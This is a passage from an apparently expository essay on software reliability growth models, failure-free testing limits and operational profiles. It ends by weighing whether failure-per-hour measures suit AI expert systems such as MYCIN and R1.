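A model with the wrong curve can make independent failures look like a cluster, which may explain T1's burst of seven failures in its twelfth hour. After the 98th failure, Musa and Ackerman's fit of the basic model predicts 1.70 failures per hour of testing, twice the 0.85 they expected in operation. At that rate, the chance of six or more failures in the rest of the hour is less than 1%. The logarithmic curve through the 40th and 90th failures predicts about 3.5 failures per hour of testing at that point, which raises the chance to an unremarkable 13% or so.

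### Repairs and other changes

The fault reduction factor, B, allows for imperfect repair by increasing the total number of failures from ω₀ to ω₀/B. This works if bad repairs are spread evenly through testing and the faults they introduce have the same hazard rate as the old ones. Near the end of testing, even one such fault can greatly increase the failure intensity. In Rushby's example program, each fault has a hazard rate of about 0.11 failures per hour and the target intensity is 0.000454, so a single bad repair near the end would multiply the intensity by about 245.

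Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, because the new fault may cause failures far more often than the old one did. They thought the only way to be confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time without a failure. They wrote that most growth models either assume perfect repair or average out the setbacks, which they considered unacceptable for safety-critical software.

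Bishop and Bloomfield were more optimistic about the long run. The limit of 1/(eτ) also applies to a fault that a repair introduces, with τ measured from the time of the repair. After enough further testing, the new fault can contribute hardly more to the program's failure intensity than the one it replaced. However, if programmers misdiagnose faults and need to see d failures from each one before correcting it, the bound on the failure intensity remains d times as high.

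New features make the forecast wrong in a similar way. After 20 hours of testing, Rushby's program has an expected intensity of 1.35 failures per hour. If developers then add code with 45 new faults of the same kind, the intensity rises to 6.35, and testers need another 15.5 hours to bring it back to 1.35. If a team's new code keeps adding faults as fast as the team removes them, the team will record a steady failure rate, and the basic model can't give a finite estimate of the failures to come.

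Cleanroom teams faced this problem routinely, because they delivered software in increments of 5,000 to 15,000 lines, and each increment added untested code to code already under test. Mills and colleagues suggested modelling the increments separately or estimating the contribution of each newly released part. Either method works only if each part produces enough failures to support an estimate.

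### Which model predicts better

The basic model has predicted better than the evidence on unequal faults suggests it should. Tandem Computers (1996) compared nine growth models and found that the simple exponential, which has the same curve as the basic model, was the most stable and predicted best. The comparison also supported Musa's choice of time axis, because processor time was the best measure of the amount of testing, and neither calendar time nor the number of test cases gave credible results.

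One possible explanation is that forecasts are usually short-range. In the table of testing times, the basic and logarithmic models differ by less than 5% on the time needed to halve the initial failure intensity. A project that uses the model to plan the next few weeks of testing may never reach the failure intensities at which the two models' predictions differ substantially. Good results on such projects are therefore weak evidence for a forecast that extends to a hundredth of the initial intensity.

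In *A Standardized Software Reliability Measurement Methodology* (1991), Stanko, an Air Force captain, chose both models for measuring the reliability of software in new weapon systems. He judged the candidates on seven criteria, including predictive validity, the quality of their assumptions and simplicity. Using both models helps because a manager who sees a wide gap between their forecasts can tell that the answer depends on the choice of curve.

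Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no single model could be trusted everywhere and that there was no way to pick the right one in advance. They recommended running many models on a project's own failure data, checking the accuracy of each model's earlier predictions, and relying only on models that had predicted well. They thought this could give accurate predictions in many cases, though only for modest reliability targets. The check uses only failures that have already happened, so it cannot detect a curve that will become inaccurate later.

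The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review for the US Department of Defense, was much harsher. It judged growth models to be of "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development, mainly because repairs sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not rise steadily. According to the review, nonhomogeneous Poisson models, which include both of Musa's, often lead to poor inferences and management decisions. It preferred predictions based on measurements of the code and its history, such as the code's complexity and the number of lines recently changed. However, the relevant chapter supports its verdict on growth models with general arguments and does not report a head-to-head test of forecasts.

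Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025), in *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, ran such a test on 60 sets of failure counts from commercial and open-source projects. For each project they fitted six traditional curves to the first half of the record and used the one with the closest fit to forecast the cumulative number of failures in the second half. The six included the Goel–Okumoto model, which has the same curve as the basic model, but did not include the logarithmic model. The median error was 15.5%. A neural network had a median error of 11.9% and did better on 38 projects, worse on 21 and about the same on one. The network had learned entirely from artificial failure records generated from four traditional growth models, so its advantage came from combining the shapes of the traditional curves more flexibly.

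A manager deciding whether to release a program needs to know how many failures are still to come. A 15% error in the cumulative count can mean a much larger error in that number, because testers have already seen most of the failures counted. Musa and Ackerman's forecast of 105 failures for T1 was only 19% below the 130 that testers had found by hour 20.7, but it predicted 7 further failures and testers found 32.

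The data are also limited. *Good enough reliability models*, an essay on the Shape of Code blog, argues that there is too little data to be confident that any model consistently predicts better than the others, and that nearly all of it comes from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s. Kim and colleagues listed newer collections, including one with 88 records from open-source projects, but warned that many public data sets are small, old or inconsistent. They added that it is hard to tell how many defects remained when data collection stopped. Without that number, nobody can directly check a model's estimate of total defects.

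Musa and Ackerman conceded that the basic model's assumptions "may not always be satisfied in practice" but maintained that it usually gives useful results. They valued it mainly because engineers could predict its parameters before testing. They recommended the logarithmic model when the operational profile is highly uneven, with some functions used constantly and others hardly ever. The assumption of equal hazard rates is least plausible in such a program, because a fault's hazard rate depends heavily on which function contains it.

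## What the model assumes about test inputs, and how much testing a claim needs

Musa's models estimate how often a program fails in testing. A fault's hazard rate depends on the inputs the program receives, so these estimates apply to real use only if testers draw inputs from the operational profile, with each kind of input appearing as often in testing as it will for users.

### When the mix of inputs changes

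Suppose a program receives two kinds of demand. It fails on an ordinary demand with probability 0.001 and on an unusual one with probability 0.05. Testers supply 99% ordinary demands and 1% unusual ones, so the failure rate per demand in the test is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149

If 10% of users' demands turn out to be unusual, the rate in use is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0059

The program fails about four times as often in use as in the test. A longer test with the same mix of inputs would not correct this difference, because it would only estimate the failure rate in the test more precisely.

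If the testers recorded the kind of each demand, they could reweight the results once they learned the true mix. But 10,000 test demands would include only about 100 unusual ones, with perhaps five failures. The 95% limits for the failure probability on unusual demands would then be about 0.016 and 0.113, so the rate in use could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.012. Reweighting also works only for kinds of demand that the testers tried and thought to separate, because they have no failure rate for any other kind.

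Testing with the wrong mix of demands also affects which faults programmers repair. If a single fault causes all the failures on unusual demands, its hazard rate is 0.0005 per demand in the test and 0.005 in use. After 1,000 test demands, there is a 61% chance that the fault is still undiscovered. With the users' mix, the chance would be 0.7%.

Rushby wrote that a major shift in the operational profile between testing and use can make reliability predictions inaccurate. Littlewood and Strigini knew of industrial projects whose test-based predictions had proved accurate in later use. However, they saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on software.

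### Random testing and testing compression

Rushby made an economic case for drawing test inputs at random from the operational profile. If all failures cost the same, the cost of unreliability is proportional to the failure intensity, while the cost of testing depends mainly on the time spent running tests. The best strategy therefore lowers the failure intensity most per hour of testing, which means finding the faults that common inputs trigger. Testers who concentrate on extreme values and cases the designers may have overlooked might find more bugs, but users may hardly ever encounter them. Rushby made an exception for failures that are especially costly or could endanger life, suggesting that testers identify the inputs that might cause them and test those early.

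Random testing repeats common inputs many times, so testers can save time by recording each input and skipping repeats. The program then fails more often per hour in the test than in use, so engineers divide the test's failure intensity by a testing compression factor, C. In Musa and Ackerman's case with 98 failures, C was 2.

Rushby defined C as the execution time needed to cover the whole input space in operation, divided by the time needed in test. Suppose there are N possible inputs, each takes the same time to run, and the rarest has probability p_min. In operation, the rarest input turns up once in 1/p_min demands on average. The test needs only N demands, one for each input, so

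C = 1/(N × p_min)

If the second most common input is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on, then C is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 7.5 for a thousand inputs and 21 for a billion.

These compression factors are too large for most real tests, because few tests cover the whole input space. With a billion inputs in those proportions, about half of the first million inputs that testers draw would be repeats. Skipping the repeats halves the work, so the compression factor for a test of that length is about 2 instead of 21.

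A single factor can also become wrong as programmers repair faults. Suppose the testers of the two-input program avoid repetition so thoroughly that half of their demands are unusual. The failure rate is 0.0255 per demand in test and 0.0059 in use, so C is 4.3. Programmers then fix every failure on unusual demands, which lowers the rate to 0.0005 in test and 0.0009 in use. Dividing the new test rate by 4.3 gives 0.00012, about an eighth of the true rate in use.

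The case for skipping repeated test inputs is weaker when repairs are imperfect. A bad repair may make the software fail on an input it previously handled correctly. Rushby noted that testers may therefore need to repeat earlier inputs whenever programmers change the code.

### Code coverage and input coverage

Testers often report structural coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests execute, or coverage of the input space, which is the share of possible inputs that the tests supply. Neither measures how closely the tests match the operational profile.

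Bloch's faulty line, (low + high) / 2, shows how different the three can be. A single search of a short list executes the line, so its structural coverage is complete. But the line has more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs, each a pair of positions, and a computer testing a billion pairs per second would need over 70 years to try them all. About half of the tests would trigger the fault if a tester picked pairs uniformly at random, but practically none would if the tester drew them from the operational profile of the 1990s.

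Rushby explained why even stricter forms of structural coverage can miss faults. As with Bloch's fault, whether a faulty statement causes a failure usually depends on the values of the variables when it runs. Testers can require every path through the program instead of every statement, but two inputs can follow the same path and only one of them cause a failure. A program with loops also has infinitely many paths.

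Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined how well coverage predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. They built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines by randomly choosing tests the developers had written. For each size, such as 3, 10, 30 or 100 tests, they made 1,000 suites per program. They used a tool to make thousands of altered copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and counted how many mutants each suite detected.

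They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if suites with higher coverage always detect more mutants and 0 if there is no relationship. When they ignored the size of the suites, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. But larger suites have higher coverage and detect more mutants simply because they contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, τ was generally only moderate. It dropped to about zero for one program, Joda Time, but was still between 0.46 and 0.85 for another, Apache POI. It made little difference whether they measured coverage by statements, branches or combinations of conditions.

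Coverage is therefore some evidence of a test suite's effectiveness, but much weaker evidence than the raw correlation suggests. The study also has weaknesses. The researchers treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants. Their suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found the strongest effect. They also gave each mutant the same weight, however rarely a user would trigger it, which is a problem for reliability estimates. Cai and Lyu, in *The Effect of Code Coverage on Fault Detection under Different Testing Profiles*, hypothesized that the value of coverage as an indicator depends on how testers choose their inputs, which might explain some of the disagreement among studies. Researchers have since devised coverage measures for neural networks.

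Coverage may be more useful as a sign that a test has stopped finding anything new. Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001) argued in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement* that growth models often overestimate reliability because every testing technique eventually runs out of faults it can reveal. Suppose a program has 100 faults, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 per hour, but the testers' technique can reach only 80 of them. After 50 hours the testers have found nearly all 80, and the basic model gives a failure intensity of about 0.05 per hour. If users trigger each of the other 20 faults at 0.1 per hour, the program will fail about twice an hour.

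Chen, Mathur and Rego found in *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates* that the choice of testing method affects estimates from Musa's basic model. The proposed correction uses coverage as well as time. In the version Malaiya et al. (1994) described, before fitting the model, engineers leave out test cases that add no coverage, so that a long run of uninformative tests doesn't look like an improvement in the program. But a test can run code that earlier tests covered, with new values, and still reveal a fault, as a billion-element list would have done for Bloch. If testers draw inputs from the operational profile, tests that add no coverage are part of the sample, and leaving them out makes the program look less reliable than it is.

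### Counting demands instead of hours

The input-domain model, usually credited to E. C. Nelson, does not measure time. Testers draw n demands at random from the operational profile, run the program on each, and count the failures, f. The estimated probability of failure per demand, p, is f/n. By sampling at random from the profile, testers avoid listing and weighting the inputs, which Musa had thought impractical.

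The program must stay the same throughout the test, because the estimate is for one version. The model does not depend on the number of faults or their hazard rates. If testers run the two-input program on 10,000 demands drawn in the users' mix, they can expect about 59 failures, which would give 95% limits for p of roughly 0.0044 and 0.0074. Doubling the processor's speed would not change these figures.

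Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how to convert this count into a rate over time. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

This is the formula for a constant failure rate, with λ = Kp. The time-based and input-based descriptions therefore agree when inputs arrive at a steady rate, each input has the same chance of causing a failure, and failures are independent. Independence is doubtful for a program that reads its sensors ten times a second, because successive readings are almost identical. Failures therefore tend to come in runs, and a million readings amount to far fewer than a million independent tests.

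### What failure-free testing can show

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If the probability of failure per demand is p, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A value of p is hard to believe if it makes the observed result very unlikely. To find the 95% upper bound, engineers look for the value at which a failure-free test would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

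For small p, the left-hand side is close to exp(−np), so the bound on p is about −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. For T failure-free hours at a constant failure rate λ, solving exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/T per hour. A single failure during the test raises this bound to about 4.7/T.

Demonstrating Musa and Ackerman's target of one failure in about 200,000 hours would thus take some 600,000 failure-free hours, or 68 years on one machine. Safety-critical systems have far stricter targets. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini quoted a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft, and one of 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor in urban trains. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) added the examples of the protection systems for an existing and a proposed British nuclear reactor.

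| Requirement | Maximum failure rate | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B reactor protection system | 10⁻⁷ per demand | 30 million demands |
| Proposed UK EPR reactor protection system | 10⁻⁹ per demand | 3 billion demands |
| Civil aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |
| Urban train processor | 10⁻¹² per hour | 3 trillion hours (342 million years) |

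Even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries several critical systems. The aircraft figure is therefore less excessive than it looks. The same formula gives the test mileage a driving system needs.

All these bounds apply only to the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose we don't know the two-input program's failure probabilities, and it handles 3,000 demands in the testers' mix without failing. The bound is 0.001 per demand, but only about 30 of the demands were unusual, so the failure probability on unusual demands could still be as high as 0.095. If 10% of users' demands are unusual, the failure rate in use could be 0.0095, almost ten times the bound.

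### Ways round the limit

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA and were concerned with flight-control software, considered several ways to avoid such long tests. The simplest is to run many copies at once. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

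Growth models extrapolate from failures that testers have already seen, but they don't make it practical to test for very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment on six programs. For one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a curve with the same shape as the logarithmic model, in which each repair divided the failure probability by about four. At ten inputs per second, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in ten hours requires a probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that probability, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a curve fitted to a handful of failures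 holds over many more orders of magnitude.

Testing faster than real time is more promising for systems that receive few inputs. If a system receives one input per day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same target drops to 1.3 years. A flight-control program can't be sped up this way, because it already handles ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli added that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

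Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, far more of the failures coincided than independence would predict.

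Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that versions can fail together even if the teams that write them share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two versions of the two-input program each fail with probability 0.001 on ordinary demands and 0.05 on unusual ones, and their failures are independent within each kind. If 90% of users' demands are ordinary and 10% are unusual, both versions fail on a fraction 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025 of demands. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.0059² = 0.000035, about a seventh of that. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to count them directly, which brings back the original problem of how much testing a claim needs.

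### Using prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it, how it was written, and how similar programs have performed. They can use this knowledge through Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior distribution, which states how probable each failure rate is before testing, and combine it with the likelihood of the test results to get a posterior distribution. Supporters argue that good prior evidence can greatly shorten testing.

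Littlewood and Strigini favoured Bayesian methods and worked out how much they could achieve. They began with an observer who considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, the posterior density is t₀ exp(−λt₀). Averaging exp(−λt), the probability of surviving another t hours, over this distribution gives

R(t) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and only about a 0.1% chance of running a million.

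They then asked what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the program had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In their most favourable example, the observer already put that chance at 45.8%, and the test raised it to 50%. Almost all the final confidence came from the observer's prior belief, so that belief needs nearly as much evidence as the claim itself.

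A different kind of prior can do more. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good development practice and formal proof are better evidence that a program has no faults at all than that its failure rate is below some particular number. Suppose the evidence justifies a 90% belief that the program is free of faults. Let y be the chance that a faulty version would survive the test. After a failure-free test, the probability of a failure in a further period of the same length is

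0.1 × y(1 − y) / (0.9 + 0.1y)

This probability never exceeds 0.026, whatever the value of y, compared with 0.5 for the observer who started from ignorance. The advantage shrinks for longer forecasts. For a period thousands of times as long as the test, the upper limit approaches 10%, the level of doubt before testing began.

The 90% can be estimated from the development method's record. If the method has succeeded in all n of its previous applications, and the observer knew nothing else about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give 90%. But someone must first establish that all eight programs were free of faults, which is harder than showing that they seldom failed. The new program must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. Eighteen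 years later they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

Engineers can also design a plant or vehicle so that its safety does not depend on one extremely reliable program. The British nuclear industry did this by using separate, redundant safety mechanisms and never assuming a failure probability lower than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. About 30,000 failure-free demands can support a claim of 10⁻⁴. Later writers took figures such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to be Littlewood and Strigini's limit on what anyone could demonstrate. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini denied having set such a limit, because it depends on the system and the evidence available.

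By then, faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought that as the number of test runs grew, other doubts mattered more, such as whether the simulation was faithful and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if each output is correct, could be trusted. If there is a 5% chance that the oracle cannot recognize the failure that matters, no number of failure-free runs will reduce that chance.

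## The objection that AI failures depend on inputs and knowledge

A test oracle for conventional software usually relies on a written specification of what the program should do. Rushby found that AI programs of the 1980s generally had no such specification. A wrong diagnosis might look reasonable when the program produced it and be discovered only at an autopsy or when mechanics took an engine apart. Musa's models start from a count of failures, but users of these programs could easily miss the failures they were supposed to count.

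Rushby concentrated on expert systems, programs that apply specialist knowledge to tasks such as diagnosis. Many store this knowledge as if–then rules drawn from human experts, and a separate program, the inference engine, chooses which rules to apply and in what order. A natural objection to using Musa's models for expert systems is that an expert system fails when it meets a case its rules do not cover, however long it has been running, so failures per hour is the wrong measure. Rushby did not make this objection, but his report contains much of the material for it.

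### What Rushby claimed and what he left open

In his two-page chapter on the reliability of AI systems, he argued that if these systems were to work where reliability must be high and measurable, engineers would need the same kind of failure data and models that they had for conventional software. He had no such data, so he would not guess whether the basic model applied, and he was just as cautious about predicting its parameters. The link between a program's length and its number of faults came from conventional projects, and he thought it dangerous to assume that it would hold for AI systems. He also thought that counting an expert system's rules was unlikely to show how competent it was, because the content of the rules might matter more than their number.

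Elsewhere he listed conditions typical of AI development that make reliability forecasts inaccurate: unclear failures, a shift in the operational profile after testing, and continuous change to the software. None of them is an objection to measuring exposure by running time. He was not even surprised that execution time works well for conventional programs, because the number of failures should depend mostly on how much a program has been exercised.

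His main worry about testing AI programs was fragility. Rules of thumb can make very similar inputs produce very different outputs, for instance when several rules apply and the inference engine chooses between them on a minor detail. Good behaviour on test cases is then a poor guide to behaviour on others. He recommended changing each test case slightly to see whether the answer changed a lot. The developers of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, had tried something similar with the numerical confidence factors in its rules, and found that the exact values made little difference. So at least one expert system was less fragile than he feared, although its developers had varied the rules and not the patient cases, as his test would require.

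For critical applications, Rushby recommended abandoning expert systems whose rules are not based on a causal model. He cited a comparison by Pearce of two programs that diagnosed faults in a satellite's power supply. One had 110 hand-written rules and correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The other had 75 rules, generated automatically from a model of the power supply, and correctly diagnosed all 14. This favours models over hand-written rules, but 14 cases are very few. If they were a random sample, even a perfect score would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 19%.

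He advised collecting failure data for AI programs, studying whether the established reliability growth models fit the data, and developing new models if necessary.

He has since taken a harder line on critical systems. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby required near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they considered infeasible for AI and machine learning. They wrote that testing alone is not enough when very high confidence is necessary. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they therefore urged engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". This argument is about how well anyone can understand a component, so it would hold even if failures per hour were a good measure.

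### Service and competency requirements

In 1988 Rushby proposed to remedy missing specifications by separating the requirements that engineers can state precisely from those they can't. Service requirements cover the conventional side of a program, such as its input and output formats, its speed and its ability to explain an answer. Competency requirements cover whatever calls for knowledge or human skill. The desired competency is how well the program should perform, usually compared with human experts, and the minimum competency is the worst performance allowed.

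His example was AALPS, an expert system that plans how to load an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Its service requirements might include returning a plan within a set time. Its desired competency is a nearly optimal plan, but the best plan is hard to define and even harder to verify. Its minimum competency, which is much easier to state, is that the aircraft's balance stays within set limits throughout, even though crews may have to move heavy equipment around inside the aircraft and drop it by parachute. A second program can check this by computing the centre of gravity at every stage.

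With such a checker, engineers can count violations of the minimum requirement automatically. If they draw 30,000 loads at random from the operational profile and every plan is safe, they can claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per plan, just as for conventional software. Rushby listed reliability analysis among the techniques that precise minimum requirements would make possible, and he thought mathematical proof might be feasible for some of these requirements. A proof would cover every plan the program could produce, so the mix of loads would no longer matter.

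For diagnosis and classification, minimum requirements leave out much of what users care about. In another of his examples, a program that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile must call an aircraft hostile if its fire-control radar has locked on to you. A program could satisfy that rule and still misidentify most aircraft.

When software is judged against a desired competency, its failure count depends on the standard used. In one evaluation of MYCIN, a panel of experts judged recommendations from the program and from nine people, ranging from students to faculty members, without knowing who or what had made each one. The experts approved 65% of MYCIN's recommendations, so its failure rate was 35% by their standard. But none of the nine people scored above 62.5%, so MYCIN would have met a requirement to match them.

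Sometimes the measure of skill doesn't give a failure count. Rushby described an expert system that predicted the severity of hailstorms. Over 453 cases, the correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes was 0.38, compared with 0.36 for a simple weighted sum of the measurements. To fit a reliability model, someone would first have to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and could get almost any failure rate by changing that threshold.

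### The objection step by step

Clearer criteria would not answer the objection about inputs and knowledge, which runs as follows:

1. A failure rate per hour describes a program only if running time stands in for a steady sample of inputs.
2. An AI program succeeds or fails according to whether the input falls within what it knows.
3. More running on familiar inputs therefore says little about unfamiliar ones.
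4. So the failure rate is not a property of the program alone.

Rushby made only part of this argument. He wrote that the knowledge in a system ultimately determines how well it performs, and he quoted the computer scientist Peter Denning's warning that expert systems may show important gaps in knowledge at unexpected times. That comes close to saying that success depends on the program's knowledge. The premise about running time is a reconstruction based on his remarks about operational profiles. The step from familiar to unfamiliar inputs is also largely a reconstruction, because he warned against extrapolating from test cases on the grounds of fragility, which makes a program unpredictable even on inputs that resemble the tested ones. He accepted the conclusion for software in general, giving the example of a text editor that had one reliability for a secretary and another for a hacker.

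### A diagnostic program in two clinics

Suppose a rule-based program has no rules for one rare disease, so it misdiagnoses every patient who has it and diagnoses all other patients correctly. Each diagnosis takes 3.6 seconds of processor time, so the program diagnoses 1,000 patients per processor hour. One patient in 1,000 has the disease in a general clinic, and one in 20 has it in a specialist clinic.

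| | General clinic | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per patient | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Failures per processor hour | 1 | 50 |
| Failures per patient, processor twice as fast | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Failures per processor hour, processor twice as fast | 2 | 100 |

Measuring failures per patient instead of per hour removes the effect of the processor, but the same program still fails 50 times as often in one clinic as in the other. Only the failure probabilities for each kind of patient are the same in every clinic, at 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for those without it. An engineer who knew these probabilities could calculate the failure rate for any clinic from its share of patients with the disease.

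Testers who don't know about the gap are worse off. If they try the program on 1,000 patients in the general clinic, they have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. If they see none, they would calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.003 failures per patient. This is correct for the general clinic, but the failure rate in the specialist clinic is about 17 times that bound.

### Time as a measure of exposure

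Defenders of Musa's models can reply that conventional programs behave the same way. Bloch's binary search also failed only on certain inputs, and running it on short lists would never have revealed the fault. In reliability theory, the missing rules are a fault whose fail set is the patients with the disease. In the general clinic, that fault has a hazard rate of one failure per processor hour, and the usual formulas apply.

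Musa and Ackerman used execution time only to measure how many random inputs a program had met, and never claimed that running time causes failures. They wrote that a single input bit out of thousands may separate a run that succeeds from one that fails, so conventional software can be as fragile as anything Rushby described. Engineers who could not measure execution time directly could count commands or transactions and multiply by the average time each one takes. Musa and Ackerman also required engineers to define significant failures and the operational profile first. They would therefore have agreed that a failure rate per hour needs a steady sample of inputs.

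The premise about knowledge is too simple. An expert system can fail on a case that its rules cover, because two rules conflict or because the inference engine takes a logically unsound shortcut to save time. Most of the code in an AI system is also ordinary software, with ordinary bugs. Conventional programs contain knowledge too, in the form of procedures. A payroll program with no code for a new tax fails for the same reason as the diagnostic program. But the premise is right that an AI program can be wrong without any bug in its code. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes this point about systems that learn from data.

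The way testers choose inputs determines whether more running reveals anything about unfamiliar ones. If they draw 10,000 patients at random from the general clinic, they can expect about ten with the disease, and they will discover the gap even if nobody had thought of it. If they work from a list of diseases, they may miss the gap. Expert systems are particularly at risk because the specialists who supply the rules may also supply the test cases. If they forget a disease, it will be missing from both, and the program will pass the tests despite the gap.

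In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), Hong, Lian and colleagues argued that AI depends on its operating environment more than conventional software does, which works in relatively stable conditions. For a system that learns from examples, they included the training data in the definition of that environment, so an object missing from the data lies outside the conditions the system was intended for. Their claim is more modest than the objection, and a difference of degree is plausible. But conventional software does not always run in stable conditions either, since Bloch's fault became dangerous when lists grew longer.

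Hong and colleagues also proposed a model that separates the environment's contribution from the system's. For each kind of troublesome event, they multiply the rate at which it arrives by the probability that the system fails when it does, then add the results to get the failure rate. For the diagnostic program, the only kind of event is the arrival of a patient with the disease. The arrival rate is 1 per processor hour in the general clinic and 50 in the specialist one, and the failure probability is 1 in both. Under this model, the failure rate is not a property of the program alone, but engineers can still measure the quantities that determine it. However, they have to know the kinds of event in advance, and the testers in the general clinic did not.

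### Where AI programs are still harder to measure

So the objection does not show that execution time suits conventional software but not AI. Several practical difficulties remain, and they tend to be worse for AI programs.

Unclear criteria can make a test result meaningless. R1 was an expert system that chose and arranged the components of VAX computers. Its developers planned to test it on batches of 50 customer orders, but instead used the ten most recent orders in each round and accepted the program after five rounds. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Rushby blamed the choice of test cases, many of which were trivial, and John McDermott, who developed R1, admitted that it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

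The test's small size cannot fully explain the discrepancy. If at least 40% of orders needed changes, the chance that a random batch of ten would need none is below 1%. Either the orders had become harder or the later reviewer was applying a different standard. A different standard is quite possible, because the original evaluators had disagreed about the right way to configure a computer. Without an agreed standard, nobody can tell how many of the changes corrected failures.

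Failures may also come in clusters, because one gap in a program's knowledge can affect many similar cases. Suppose the rare disease is infectious and reaches the general clinic in outbreaks of five patients, with the same average of one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing no failure among 1,000 patients rises from 37% to 82%. After such a test, the 95% upper bound should be 0.015 failures per patient instead of 0.003. Conventional programs can also fail in clusters, for example when a control program reads nearly identical values from a sensor. Testers who assume a Poisson process will be overconfident when either kind of program fails this way.

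Execution time is a poorer measure of the number of inputs when some inputs take much longer than others. An expert system may search for a long time when none of its rules fits. If each patient with the disease takes 36 seconds instead of 3.6, the specialist clinic has only about 35 times as many failures per processor hour as the general clinic, although it still has 50 times as many per patient. In experiments by Niwa and colleagues that Rushby cited, the time a small expert system took to reach an answer also grew almost linearly with the size of its knowledge base. If the time is proportional to the number of rules, doubling the rules halves the failures per processor hour even if no diagnosis changes. Counting patients avoids both errors, which is a good reason to count calls to an AI algorithm instead of hours, as Hong and colleagues do.

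Counting patients does not help when the knowledge keeps changing. Supporting a claim of at most 0.001 failures per patient takes about 3,000 patients without a failure, all diagnosed by the same version of the program. If the clinic sees 500 patients a week, the developers have to leave the rules unchanged for six weeks. Rushby described AI programs as the product of continuous tinkering, often with no clear point at which they were finished. The standard for a correct diagnosis can also change. When doctors learn to recognize a new form of a disease, a diagnosis that matched expert opinion last year becomes a failure, even though the program and its patients are the same.

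Hong and colleagues added that AI algorithms may contain intrinsic errors that nobody can remove, a possibility that Bastani and Chen had included in a modified reliability model in 1990. Repairing an AI program may also cause problems elsewhere in it. In a rule-based system, a new rule can compete with all the existing ones, and Rushby thought the main difficulty in maintaining such systems was understanding the overall effect of a change. Researchers were working on ways to divide the rules into groups so that an engineer could change one group without understanding the rest.

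Suppose the developers of the diagnostic program add rules that recognize 95% of patients with the rare disease but also wrongly assign it to 0.5% of everyone else. In the specialist clinic, failures fall from 0.05 per patient to

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.00725

In the general clinic, they rise from 0.001 per patient to

0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.005

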